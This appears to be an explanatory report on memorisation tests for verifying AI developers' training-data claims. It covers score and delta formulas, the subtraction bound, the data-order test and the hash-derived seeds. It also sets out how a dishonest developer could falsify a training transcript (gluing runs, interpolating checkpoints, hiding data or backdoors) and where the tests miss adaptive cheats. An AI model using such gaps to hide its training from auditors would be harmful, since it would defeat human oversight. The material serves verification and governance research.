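# Memorisation tests for detecting false training-data claims, and how robust they are

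## The problem of checking which data a model was trained on

A memorisation test checks whether a developer has told the truth about the data used to train a machine-learning model. An auditor runs the test on copies of the model saved during training. For a while after training on a piece of text, a neural network predicts that text a little better than similar text it has never processed, so the auditor can look for this effect on each stretch of data that the developer claims to have used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed the main set of such tests as part of a toolkit for Proof-of-Training-Data (PoTD), the paper's term for convincing a third party which data produced a given model.

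Auditors would want to know what data a model was trained on because questioning the finished model reveals only some of what it can do, and developers can hide abilities from that kind of probing. Choi and colleagues argue that auditors could better target their examination if they knew how much data went into the model, and whether it included material such as texts on writing software exploits or the data developers use to make models safer. Governments have a further reason to check training data. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring the chips behind large training runs, Shavit (2023) observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who only counts chips cannot tell them apart.

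Current law relies largely on developers' own reports. California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act both require summaries of training data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe an "enforcement gap" between these requirements and any means of ensuring that the summaries are accurate. Some self-reports contain no useful detail. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors tell public agencies, quotes a seller of object-detection software that gave no details of its proprietary datasets but called its practice "exceeding industry best-practice standards". Detailed reports can also be false. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a scoring scheme for the EU summaries, includes the question of whether the information in a field is accurate. A scorer can compare the summary with the developer's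 other documents, but if the developer wrote all of them, their agreement is weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

The same difficulty arises between businesses. Companies that want a model adapted to their own field often pay a cloud provider to train it. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OVIG* that the provider may skip part of the work to save money. It may also insert a backdoor, so that an unlikely input sets off behaviour the customer never asked for.

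### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training consists in adjusting them. The loss measures how far the model's prediction for an example falls from the right answer; for a language model, it is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next. At each gradient step the training program takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction the weights would have to move for the average loss on that batch to fall fastest, and moves them a short way in that direction:

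$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1})$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of all weights after step $t$, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss on the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128. One pass through the data, called an epoch, took 390 steps, and they trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

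Developers routinely save a model's weights at intervals during a long training run. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and the data used for training between two consecutive checkpoints are called a segment. Developers also hold some examples out of training. The loss on these held-out data measures how well the model performs on examples it was not trained on, so an auditor can use it as a baseline for the loss on the training examples.

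### Prover, Verifier and a valid proof

In this literature, the Prover is the developer who trained the model and reports on it, and the Verifier is the auditor. The Prover gives the Verifier a training transcript with three parts: the ordered dataset $D$; the settings $M$, meaning everything else needed to repeat the run, including the random seeds; and the checkpoints from the starting weights $W_0$ to the final weights $W^*$. The 2023 proposal assumes that the Verifier may see the whole transcript and will keep it secret.

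Let $D^*$ be the data that the Prover really used, and $M^*$ the real settings. Choi and colleagues define a valid PoTD protocol by two conditions on the Verifier's procedure $V$, which returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". An honest report passes with high probability:

$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*, c_2) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta_1$$

And for every cheating procedure that is computationally feasible, a report $(D, M, J)$ with $D \neq D^*$ fails with high probability:

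$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*, c_2) = 0] \ge 1 - \delta_2$$

$J$ is the supporting evidence, in practice the checkpoints. The term $c_2$ covers the Verifier's random choices, such as which segments to examine, and both error rates $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ must be far below one half. The final weights are the same in both lines because the Verifier has the real model, so the Prover can lie only about how that model was trained. The second condition is demanding because a cheating Prover starts from the true record and may use any feasible amount of computing to doctor it.

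Read literally, the definition also requires the Verifier to reject a report that differs from the truth in one example. No check that takes little compute will do that, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. They try to catch reports that are false about a substantial fraction of the data, and they offer heuristics without proving that these satisfy the definition. Shavit had earlier defined a broader problem, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, which covers the training settings as well as the data. His version is closer to what can be tested, because a report counts as false only when the insertions and deletions that separate it from the true data, or the differences in settings, exceed a threshold.

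A protocol that meets the definition must ensure uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means that the Prover cannot find a second dataset that would honestly yield the same final weights. This fails if there are no restrictions on permissible runs, since a Prover can declare that the weights started out at $W^*$ and that no training took place. Faithfulness means that the Verifier should be able to detect when the reported checkpoints could not have come from training on the reported data. Re-running the right segment of training will expose an unfaithful report, but it cannot expose a false report that exploits a failure of uniqueness, because every step of that report can be reproduced. The memorisation tests mainly serve faithfulness, while rules that fix the starting weights and the order of the data serve uniqueness. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Choi, Shavit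 and Duvenaud replaced these two requirements with a list of attacks to defeat, which is easier to test against but leaves open whether the list is complete.

These checks assume that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that stands to gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still appear compliant. A check only has to make discovery likely enough to deter such a Prover. Shavit adds that the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will apply, and that Verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. If a test is published, a Prover can tailor its cheating to pass it, so a test that catches a careless Prover may not catch an adaptive attacker.

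### Why the Verifier cannot simply repeat the training

The obvious check is to retrain the model on the reported data and compare the results. According to Choi and colleagues, a government that did this often would have to spend as much on computing for audits as all AI developers combined. Shavit also notes that developers will not want to reveal their data and weights, and that a cleverly forged training transcript might still reproduce the target weights.

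An honest re-run would not produce the same weights either. Computers round their results, so the order in which a chip adds up a long list of numbers slightly affects the total, and different chips add in different orders. The discrepancies grow as training proceeds. Jia and colleagues repeated the full training of one small classifier with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The two sets of final weights were 0.955 times as far apart as those of two independently trained models. When they re-ran single steps from logged weights, the figure was 0.001. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations lowered the full-run figure only to 0.569, slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Even a Verifier with unlimited computing power would do better to check such a run in pieces.

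Cryptographic proofs can in principle certify a computation without repeating it, but Su and colleagues still judge them costly and difficult to deploy for routine training of large models.

### What the toolkit took from Proof-of-Learning

Proof-of-Learning (PoL) already used the idea of checking training in pieces. Jia and colleagues designed it for disputes over who trained a model and for training outsourced to workers the owner does not trust. The trainer logs the weights every $k$ steps, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a cryptographic fingerprint of those examples. A verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look randomly drawn. Then, within each epoch, the verifier ranks the logged intervals by how far the weights moved, re-runs those with the largest changes, and accepts the proof if each re-run ends within a set tolerance of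 the logged result. The verifier checks the largest changes because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger joining up unrelated weights will probably need a large jump somewhere. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers later found ways to forge such proofs with little computation.

Choi and colleagues kept the re-running, in a form that PoL researchers had since revised. In segment retraining, the Verifier starts from the reported checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data listed for segment $i$, and arrives at weights $\hat W_i$. The segment passes if

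$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)} < \varepsilon$$

with probability above $1-\delta$ over the hardware noise. The top line is the distance between the re-run result and the reported one; the bottom line is the average distance that the two travelled from their common starting point. Suppose that both lie 10 units from $W_{i-1}$ and 0.5 units from each other. The ratio is then 0.05. Two moves of equal length at right angles would give about 1.41, and the ratio can never exceed 2. A Verifier who sets $\varepsilon$ too low will reject honest Provers for the noise in their chips, and one who sets it too high leaves room for a lie.

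Retraining is the toolkit's ground truth, but only if the Verifier also restricts what counts as training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which recommends the same procedure for randomly sampled pairs of checkpoints, warns that submitted "training" code could simply overwrite the weights with values stored in the data. Such code would reproduce the reported checkpoint perfectly.

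The greater weakness is that retraining a segment takes about as much computing as training on it did the first time, so the Verifier can retrain only a few. If the Prover has falsified five segments in a run of 100, a Verifier who retrains ten at random will miss all five about 58 per cent of the time. To improve those odds, the Verifier can run checks that need less computing on every segment and use the results to choose which ones to retrain.

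Two of these checks, the weight-change plot and the validation-loss check, also come from PoL. For the first, the Verifier computes $\lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2$ for each segment and looks for a value out of line with its neighbours. For the second, the Verifier computes the average loss on held-out data at each checkpoint and looks for a sudden jump in what should be a smooth curve. The Verifier selects for retraining any segment that fails either check, along with some segments picked at random. The random picks matter because a Prover who adds data to every segment raises the whole weight-change curve and leaves no outlier. Memorisation tests are the new addition to these checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists them alongside segment re-running as ways to establish that a transcript is the true one.

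PoTD uses these tools for a harder job. In PoL, the forger has someone else's finished model and the training data but doesn't know the random choices made during training, and succeeds only if the forgery takes less compute than the original training. In PoTD, the potential cheat is the trainer, who knows the true transcript and, according to Shavit, may be willing to pay double the cost of the run to conceal it. PoTD must also establish exactly which data the model was trained on, whereas PoL only has to establish that someone did the training. Choi and colleagues point out that a valid PoTD protocol would establish this too, because the compute follows from the size of the dataset.

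### What a cheat might falsify

A Prover could use several attacks to misreport how it trained a model. In an invented-checkpoints attack, the Prover makes up intermediate weights instead of training on the reported data. Gluing presents checkpoints from two separate runs as a single run, which conceals the data used in the second run before the join. Interpolation fills the gap between two distant checkpoints with weighted averages of both, so that one large jump becomes several small ones. Data addition means training on unreported data, and data subtraction means reporting data that the Prover did not train on.

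Which of these a Prover would choose depends on the motive. Choi and colleagues drew up a list of objectives that a Verifier might have, and behind each stands a different cheat:

| What the cheat wants | What the report falsifies | What the Verifier can see |
|---|---|---|
| To hide forbidden data | It omits data from a banned source | The reported data and the checkpoints, but none of the hidden examples |
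| To understate compute | It lists fewer examples than the Prover used, or passes off weights from an earlier run as a fresh start | How far the weights moved in each segment, and whether the starting weights match a prescribed random draw |
| To overstate training, including safety training | It lists examples that the Prover skipped | Every listed example, with the checkpoints before and after its segment |
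| To hide a backdoor | It omits a few doctored examples, or a small direct edit to the weights | The reported data and code, and a change in the weights that may be too small to stand out |
| To hide one document | It omits a single text | The text itself, if the Verifier already suspects it; otherwise nothing that points to it |

The toolkit does not yet cover the last two rows. Choi and colleagues state that it does not address small additions of data, and so cannot detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

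Replacing one dataset with another combines a subtraction and an addition. If the Prover reports $D$ but trained on $D^*$, the examples only in $D$ are the subtraction and those only in $D^*$ are the addition. Shen and colleagues make the same distinction using terms from information retrieval. Precision measures whether the disclosed data were used, and recall measures whether the developer disclosed everything. They observe that recall is harder to check, because nobody can test for data without knowing what to look for. A Prover who reports harmless text in place of forbidden text of the same length keeps the number of examples correct, so the weight-change plot may still look normal. But the Verifier can test whether the model learned from the harmless text, because it is in the report.

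## How the memorisation tests work

To test whether a model learned from a reported text, a Verifier can start with the model's loss on that text. A low loss proves little by itself, because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Any good language model will have a low loss on a standard software licence and a high loss on a page of telephone numbers. To correct for this, the Verifier compares the loss on each text with the loss on held-out texts, and the loss at each checkpoint with the loss at the one before it.

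### The score and the delta

Choi and colleagues define the memorisation score of an example $d$ at a checkpoint $W$ as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\left[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\right] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

Here $D_v$ is the set of held-out examples and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, so the score is the average held-out loss minus the loss on $d$. A positive score means that the model predicts $d$ better than the average held-out example. This comparison only makes sense if the held-out examples are similar to the training data. If they were all news articles and the training data were all computer code, the score would partly measure how much easier code is to predict than news. The protocol therefore shuffles the whole dataset and holds out the last examples, so the Prover does not choose them.

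Ideally, the Verifier would know how much better the model predicts $d$ because it trained on $d$. Earlier researchers called this counterfactual memorisation, and Choi and colleagues describe it as the concept most closely related to their score. Measuring it directly requires comparing models that trained on $d$ with models that did not. The Verifier has only one training run, so it has to use held-out examples in place of the other models.

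For a single text the score still depends heavily on how predictable the text is. The Verifier removes most of that by subtracting the text's score at the previous checkpoint, which gives the memorisation delta:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

If $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_v(W)$ stands for the average held-out loss, the terms can be regrouped:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \left[\mathcal{L}(d, W_{i-1}) - \mathcal{L}(d, W_i)\right] - \left[\bar{\mathcal{L}}_v(W_{i-1}) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}_v(W_i)\right]$$

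The delta is the fall in the loss on $d$ during segment $i$, minus the average fall on held-out examples during the same segment. Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.25 to 3.20 during segment 7. The loss on a recipe in that segment falls from 3.14 to 3.05, so its score rises from 0.11 to 0.15 and its delta is 0.04. The loss on a software licence that is not in the segment falls from 2.05 to 2.00. The licence's score is 1.20 at both checkpoints, so its delta is zero, even though its score is eight times the recipe's final score.

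*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar correction, but to show that someone else's model derives from one's own. The test checks whether the suspect model gives higher likelihoods to training examples that came later in one's own training run. Some texts are more predictable than others, which obscures this correlation, so the test subtracts the log-likelihood that an unrelated reference model gives to each text. The memorisation delta uses the previous checkpoint as the reference model, which suits the job well because it is the same model with one segment less of training.

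The deltas of the held-out examples average zero by construction, but during any segment the model gets better at some held-out texts, perhaps because the segment contained similar material, and worse at others. A positive delta for one reported example is weak evidence that the model trained on it, so the Verifier has to look at many examples together.

### The heatmap and the long-range memory check

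One way to do so is to arrange average scores in a grid, with a row for each segment of data and a column for each checkpoint. Let $\Pi_j$ be the sequence of examples that the Prover reports for segment $j$. The cell in row $j$ and column $i$ holds the average of $\mathcal{M}(d, W_i)$ over the examples $d$ in $\Pi_j$. Colouring each cell by its value makes the grid a heatmap.

If the report is true, each row starts near zero, because at the early checkpoints the segment's examples are no different from held-out ones. The row jumps at $W_j$, the first checkpoint after the model trained on those examples, and then declines, so its highest value lies on the diagonal of the grid. Choi and colleagues box each row's highest value, which makes a row with an off-diagonal peak easy to spot. As a control, they plotted the scores of one GPT-2 run against a random ordering of the same data, which showed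 that the effect depends on the order in which the model trained on the examples.

Invented or interpolated checkpoints have no particular connection with the data reported for them, so their rows can peak anywhere. But a peak on the diagonal shows only that the model trained on some of the segment. If the Prover skipped half the examples, the average score would rise about half as much and would probably still be the highest in its row.

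The Verifier can sample a small fraction $\alpha$ of each segment, such as 1 per cent, and look at only a few checkpoints on either side of the diagonal. Sampling works because the effect is spread across many examples. Choi and colleagues found that most examples in honest segments had deltas above the held-out median. A small sample could easily have missed an effect produced entirely by a handful of heavily memorised texts.

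The decline to the right of the diagonal is also useful. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier studies that followed individual texts through training. A text's likelihood rises sharply after the model first trains on it, then drifts back towards the mean. Each checkpoint from an honest run should therefore carry traces of several recent segments, and the Verifier can look for these when it suspects that the Prover has spliced two runs together.

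Take a transcript in which the Prover switches to a different run after $W_3$. The second run trained on hidden data first and then on the data reported for segments 4 and 5. The average scores, in hundredths, might look like this:

| Reported data | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_3$ | $W_4$ | $W_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Segment 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Segment 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
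| Segment 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Segment 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The diagonal is intact, so a Verifier who looked only at the row maxima would accept this transcript. The drop to zero between $W_3$ and $W_4$ in the first three rows reveals that the transcript is false. In an honest run, the top row would have continued with something like 2 and 1. But the check works only as far back as the memory lasts, and it detects nothing if the second run had recently trained on the same earlier segments.

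### The subtraction bound

A Prover who skips a third of every segment would pass both checks. To estimate how much of a segment could be missing, the Verifier has to compare the individual deltas of the reported examples with those of the held-out examples.

The held-out deltas show what happens to examples when the model does not train on them. Suppose the Verifier sets a cutoff at the 10th percentile of these deltas. About 10 per cent of any examples the model has not trained on should fall below the cutoff. Examples it did train on should have higher deltas and rarely fall below it. If many of the reported examples fall below the cutoff, some of them were probably not in the training run.

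Choi and colleagues write this using two quantities. PBQ, for "Point is Below Quantile", is 1 if an example is in the bottom fraction $p$ of the held-out deltas and 0 otherwise. FBQ, for "Fraction Below Quantile", is the average of PBQ over a set of examples:

$$\mathrm{PBQ}(d, p, W_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Pr_{d' \in D_v}\left[\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d', i) < \Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i)\right] \le p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

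$$\mathrm{FBQ}(\Pi, p, W_i) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|} \sum_{d \in \Pi} \mathrm{PBQ}(d, p, W_i)$$

The probability in the first formula is the share of held-out examples with a smaller delta than $d$, and $d$ counts if this share is at most $p$.

The published formula for PBQ has "greater than" where this report has "less than". Taken literally, the published inequality selects the top fraction $p$, the examples that few held-out examples exceed. That contradicts the surrounding text, which refers to the "bottom p-probability quantile". It would also make FBQ large for honest segments, whereas Choi and colleagues report that it is small. The July 2023 preprint and the NeurIPS version both have this inequality.

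An appendix that appears only in the NeurIPS version suggests how the slip arose. There, Choi and colleagues note that the held-out average shifts every delta at a given checkpoint by the same amount, so a Verifier who only needs to rank examples can leave it out. They write the simplified delta as $\mathcal{L}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{L}(d, W_{i-1})$, which has the opposite sign to the delta in the main text, so examples that the model learned well have the lowest values. With that sign, the published inequality correctly picks out the least memorised examples.

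Now suppose the Prover skipped a share $\kappa$ of segment $i$. Call the resulting checkpoint $W_i'$, and let $W_i$ be the checkpoint that full training would have produced. The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that the Prover skipped examples at random, so that they behave like held-out examples. The second is that the cut lies at the same delta for $W_i'$ as for $W_i$, so that the examples the Prover did use fall below it as often as they would have in an honest run. The fraction of the reported segment below the cut is then a weighted average:

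$$\mathrm{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W_i') = \kappa\,\mathrm{FBQ}(D_v, p, W_i') + (1-\kappa)\,\mathrm{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W_i)$$

The last term cannot be negative. The fraction on the left is therefore at least $\kappa$ times the held-out fraction, and dividing by the held-out fraction gives the subtraction bound $\lambda$:

$$\lambda(\Pi_i, p, W_i') = \frac{\mathrm{FBQ}(\Pi_i, p, W_i')}{\mathrm{FBQ}(D_v, p, W_i')} \ge \kappa$$

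The denominator is close to $p$ by definition. The Verifier can measure both fractions without knowing which examples the Prover skipped or what $W_i$ would have been.

Suppose $p = 0.1$ and honest training leaves 0.5 per cent of a segment's examples below the cut. If the Prover skips half the segment, the skipped half contributes $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ per cent and the other half contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ per cent. The Verifier finds 5.25 per cent of the reported examples below the cut and divides by 10 per cent, which gives a bound of 0.525 on the skipped share. The true share is 0.5, so the bound is quite tight.

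The bound is much looser when the model memorises weakly. If honest training leaves 6 per cent of examples below the cut, even an honest segment has a bound of 0.6. The Verifier then learns only that the Prover skipped at most 60 per cent of the segment, which is almost no information.

| Share skipped | Bound if honest training leaves 0.5% below the cut | Bound if honest training leaves 6% below the cut |
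|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A low bound rules out a large random subtraction, but a high bound may mean that the Prover skipped data or only that memorisation is weak. If the model retained no trace of its recent data, the bound would be about 1 whatever the Prover had done. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a high bound as a reason to retrain the segment, not as proof of cheating.

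A Verifier who knew the honest fraction could do better. In the right-hand column, a bound of 0.80 could only come from skipping half the segment. But an auditor who arrives after a developer has trained a large model has no honest run to measure that fraction on, unless they retrain some of the segments.

Choi and colleagues note that $\lambda$ remains an upper bound even if the second assumption fails, because the fraction of retained examples below the cut cannot be less than zero. The bound does depend on the first assumption. If the skipped examples closely resemble examples that the Prover kept, the model will improve on them anyway, so fewer of them will fall below the cut than the derivation assumes. This means $\lambda$ can be smaller than the share that the Prover skipped. An adaptive attacker would not choose at random which examples to skip, so the inequality alone does not protect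 against one.

Even with random skipping, $\lambda$ can come out slightly below $\kappa$. When almost no honest examples fall below the cut, the bound has no slack, so the estimate is too low if slightly fewer than 10 per cent of the skipped examples land there. Choi and colleagues report that this happened in their experiments.

Sample size also matters. With 4,800 examples from a segment, in the strong-memorisation case above, an average of 24 fall below the cut if the Prover is honest and 47 if it skipped 5 per cent. Chance variation moves these counts by about five to seven, so the Verifier can usually tell them apart. With 200 examples, the averages are one and two, which are too close to tell apart.

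Choi and colleagues advise keeping $p$ well below 0.5 and repeating the calculation with several values to confirm that the result does not depend on the choice. If the deltas follow bell curves of equal width, with the trained examples centred 1.3 standard deviations above the held-out ones, we get the 0.5 per cent in the example. The bound for an honest segment would then be 0.19 at $p = 0.5$, 0.05 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.014 at $p = 0.01$. A smaller $p$ gives a tighter bound, but the bound then depends on fewer examples. In a sample of 4,800 held-out examples, only 48 lie below the 1 per cent cut.

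### The data-order test

The Verifier also needs to know whether the model trained on the reported examples in the reported order. The order matters because the protocol makes the Prover derive it from the dataset through a random seed, so a false dataset would come with the wrong order.

The test that Choi and colleagues propose works like tossing a coin. The Verifier draws a small random sample from the whole training set $D$, calculates each example's delta at checkpoint $W_i$, and takes the median $z$. It then picks $n_t$ of the examples reported for segment $i$ and counts how many have deltas above that median:

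$$t = \sum_{j=1}^{n_t} \mathbb{I}\big(\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d_j, i) > z\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ means 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If the reported order has nothing to do with the real one, the examples listed for the segment are just a random selection from the training set. Each then has an even chance of exceeding the median, and $t$ behaves like the number of heads in $n_t$ tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least $t$ heads:

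$$\Pr[X \ge t] = \sum_{k=t}^{n_t} \binom{n_t}{k} \frac{1}{2^{n_t}}$$

With 60 of 100 examples above the median, the p-value is about 0.03. With 65 it is about 0.002.

The null hypothesis in this test is that the reported order is no better than a random one, and the Prover passes if the Verifier rejects it. Weak memorisation can therefore make an honest Prover fail. Suppose only 60 per cent of the examples in an honestly reported segment exceed the median. A Verifier who tests 100 examples and requires a p-value below 0.05 will fail that segment nearly two times in five. Choi and colleagues have the Verifier repeat a failed test with a larger sample. With 1,000 examples, about 600 should exceed the median, and the probability of at least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is less than one in a billion.

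The Verifier can also pool the counts from all checkpoints. Ten examples from each of 100 segments give 1,000 examples in total. If 550 of them exceed their medians, the p-value is below 0.001, although six out of ten at a single checkpoint would not be statistically significant. Pooling lets the Verifier confirm the overall order with few examples per segment, but it can hide cheating in a few segments. If 90 per cent of examples exceed the median in 90 honest segments and half do in ten invented ones, the total is 860 out of 1,000, still far beyond chance. The combined protocol therefore tests each segment separately.

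A segment can also pass this test with much of its data missing. Suppose 90 per cent of the examples exceed the median if the Prover trained on them, and 50 per cent if it did not. If the Prover skips half the segment, about 70 of 100 sampled examples will exceed the median, giving a p-value of about 0.00004. The subtraction bound for the same segment would be above 0.5. The two tests use different baselines. The Verifier compares the reported examples with the rest of the training set in the data-order test, because under a false order the model would have trained on them at some other time. It uses held-out examples for the subtraction bound, because the Prover may never have trained on the reported examples at all.

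The test can show which segment an example belongs to, but not where in that segment it falls. The Prover must therefore save at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. With only one, every segment would contain the whole dataset, leaving no other examples to compare it with. Choi and colleagues add that using a quantile other than the median might allow smaller samples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also rely on a random order to get exact p-values. If a developer shuffled her training data, a model independent of hers can match her training order only by chance, whatever the data contain. In their setting, the person running the test shuffled the data herself, so she has no reason to doubt that the order is random. A Verifier cannot assume that a Prover's order is random, because the Prover might have chosen it to suit its purposes.

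### The combined protocol

Choi and colleagues combine these tests with the weight-change and validation-loss checks. The Verifier keeps a list of segments to retrain and works through the transcript as follows:

1. Check that the last reported checkpoint is the model in question.
2. Compute the seed from the reported dataset, and from the seed derive the order of the data and the held-out set.
3. Check that the starting weights match the seed. If they do not, reject the transcript.
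4. For each segment, compute losses on small samples of its own examples, of held-out examples and of examples from the whole training set, and then run these checks:
   - Run the data-order test. If the segment fails, repeat the test with a larger sample. If it fails again, investigate further, for example by retraining the segment, or reject the transcript.
   - Calculate the subtraction bound. If it is above an acceptable limit, put the segment on the list.
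   - Run the weight-change and validation-loss checks. If the segment fails either, put it on the list.
5. Add some segments chosen at random from the whole run.
6. Retrain every segment on the list and compare the results with the reported checkpoints.

If a retrained segment ends too far from the reported checkpoint, the Verifier has strong evidence of a false transcript. It can then retrain the same segment several more times to see how much hardware noise alone changes the result. If the reported weights lie well outside that spread, noise is not a plausible explanation. The Verifier accepts a transcript that passes all six steps.

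The heatmap and the long-range memory check are optional. A Verifier can draw the full heatmap as a sanity check or when it suspects gluing, but the core protocol needs losses only at the two checkpoints on either side of each segment.

### What the checks cost

Choi and colleagues put the cost of the new tests at 1.3 per cent of the original training run. Let $s$ be the cost of computing the gradient for one example and $n$ the number of training examples, so that training costs $sn$. Computing only the loss takes about a third as much, because the program does not have to work backwards through the network to find the gradient. For each segment the Verifier needs four sets of losses:

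- the segment's own sample at $W_i$
- the same sample at $W_{i-1}$
- the held-out sample at $W_i$
- the sample from the whole training set at $W_i$

It already has the held-out losses at $W_{i-1}$ from the previous segment, provided that it keeps the same held-out sample throughout. Choi and colleagues recommend this anyway, because it reduces noise. If each sample is 1 per cent of a segment, the total is

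$$4 \times 0.01 \times \frac{s}{3} \times n \approx 0.013\,sn$$

This count may be slightly low. The data-order test uses deltas, so the Verifier also needs losses at $W_{i-1}$ for the sample from the whole training set. It already has those losses if it reuses one sample for every segment. If it draws a new sample each time, it must compute five sets of losses, which brings the total to about 1.7 per cent. Including ten nearby checkpoints for a heatmap would add another 3.3 per cent.

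The 1.3 per cent excludes retraining. If the run has $m$ segments and the list contains $|Q|$ of them, the compute for retraining them is $sn\,|Q|/m$. Retraining five segments out of 100 takes 5 per cent of the original compute, nearly four times as much as the memorisation and data-order tests together. Whether the whole audit takes little compute therefore depends on how many honest segments the checks flag by mistake.

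That number depends on thresholds that Choi and colleagues mostly leave open. They do not say how high the subtraction bound may go before a segment needs retraining, how large a jump in held-out loss is suspicious, how far a weight change may depart from its neighbours, or how many segments to pick at random. They suggest that the Verifier choose based on its retraining budget and how small a subtraction it wants to catch, and they leave the best settings for the weight-change check and the random segments to future work. Until someone sets these values for a particular kind of training run, nobody can calculate how often the protocol would reject an honest Prover or accept a dishonest one.

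## Whether a second dataset could fit the same model

Memorisation tests show whether a series of checkpoints fits the reported data, but they do not rule out another dataset that would also fit. If a Prover finds a second dataset that actually produces the same weights, retraining cannot expose the Prover either. The protocol therefore restricts how a Prover may set up a training run, though the evidence that this restriction works is mostly theoretical.

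In ordinary training, the developer chooses the starting weights and the content of each batch, and both choices would help in a search for a second dataset that fits the same model. If the starting weights lie very close to $W^*$, training on the false data only has to change them slightly. Choi and colleagues note that statistical checks on whether the starting weights look random are too loose to prevent this. A developer can also push the model in a chosen direction by picking or altering the examples in each batch based on the current weights.

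### A seed computed from the data

To take away both choices, Choi and colleagues make the Prover derive the starting weights and the data order from the dataset itself. The derivation uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, random-looking string. The same file always gives the same string, and the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. The Prover hashes each example, joins the results, adds a number $s_{\text{rand}}$ of its own choosing, and hashes the whole:

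$$s(D, s_{\text{rand}}) = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means concatenation. One public generator produces the starting weights from the seed $s$, and another uses the seed to produce the order of the data. The Verifier can repeat the calculation from the dataset or from the hashes of the examples alone.

Suppose a developer trains on ten million documents and later wants to deny having used one of them. Deleting it from the report changes the seed, which gives starting weights unrelated to the real ones and randomly reshuffles the documents. Most of the documents that the report lists for segment 3, for example, then influenced the model at some other time, so the data-order test fails throughout the run. The test could not detect one missing document in ten million if the others kept their positions, but it can detect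 the reshuffling.

This only works if the Prover decides to lie after training. A Prover who plans ahead can compute the seed from the dataset it intends to report, use the initial weights and data order that the seed determines, and also train on hidden data. Choi and colleagues class this as data addition and rely on the weight-change check and retraining to detect it, but these can miss small additions.

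The number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets a developer run several experiments on the same data with different random starts. It has 32 bits, so a dishonest Prover can try about 4.3 billion values. Changing one character of the dataset also produces a new seed, so the 32 bits do not really cap the number of attempts. The Verifier's thresholds have to allow for this. If a run has five segments and each passes the data-order test when its p-value is below 0.05, a random order passes all five about three times in ten million, and more than 1,000 of the 4.3 billion values would pass by chance. With 20 segments the chance is about $10^{-26}$ per order, so finding one that passes would take an infeasible number of attempts. Even an order that passed would come with the wrong starting weights. The Prover would have to put false weights at the start of the transcript, where retraining the first segment would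 expose them.

Choi and colleagues assume that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealised function that gives a fresh random answer to every new input. Finding two seeds with similar starting weights or similar data orders would then require guessing and checking, which takes exponential time for large models and datasets. No real function is a random oracle, and they leave finding a more suitable cryptographic assumption to later work. Cryptographers often make this assumption, and it is probably not the weakest part of the scheme.

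The data order is useful only to the extent that the Verifier can test it, and the two checkpoints per pass that the data-order test requires are a bare minimum. Suppose deltas follow bell curves of equal width and training on an example raises its delta by 1.3 standard deviations. With many segments per pass, about 90 per cent of a true segment's examples exceed the training-set median. With two segments, half of the training set is recent at any checkpoint, which raises the median, so only about 74 per cent exceed it.

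The scheme also needs the whole dataset before training begins. Choi and colleagues extend it to data that arrive in instalments by using a new seed for each, but this works only if every instalment has too many possible orders for the Prover to search. They cannot extend it to reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

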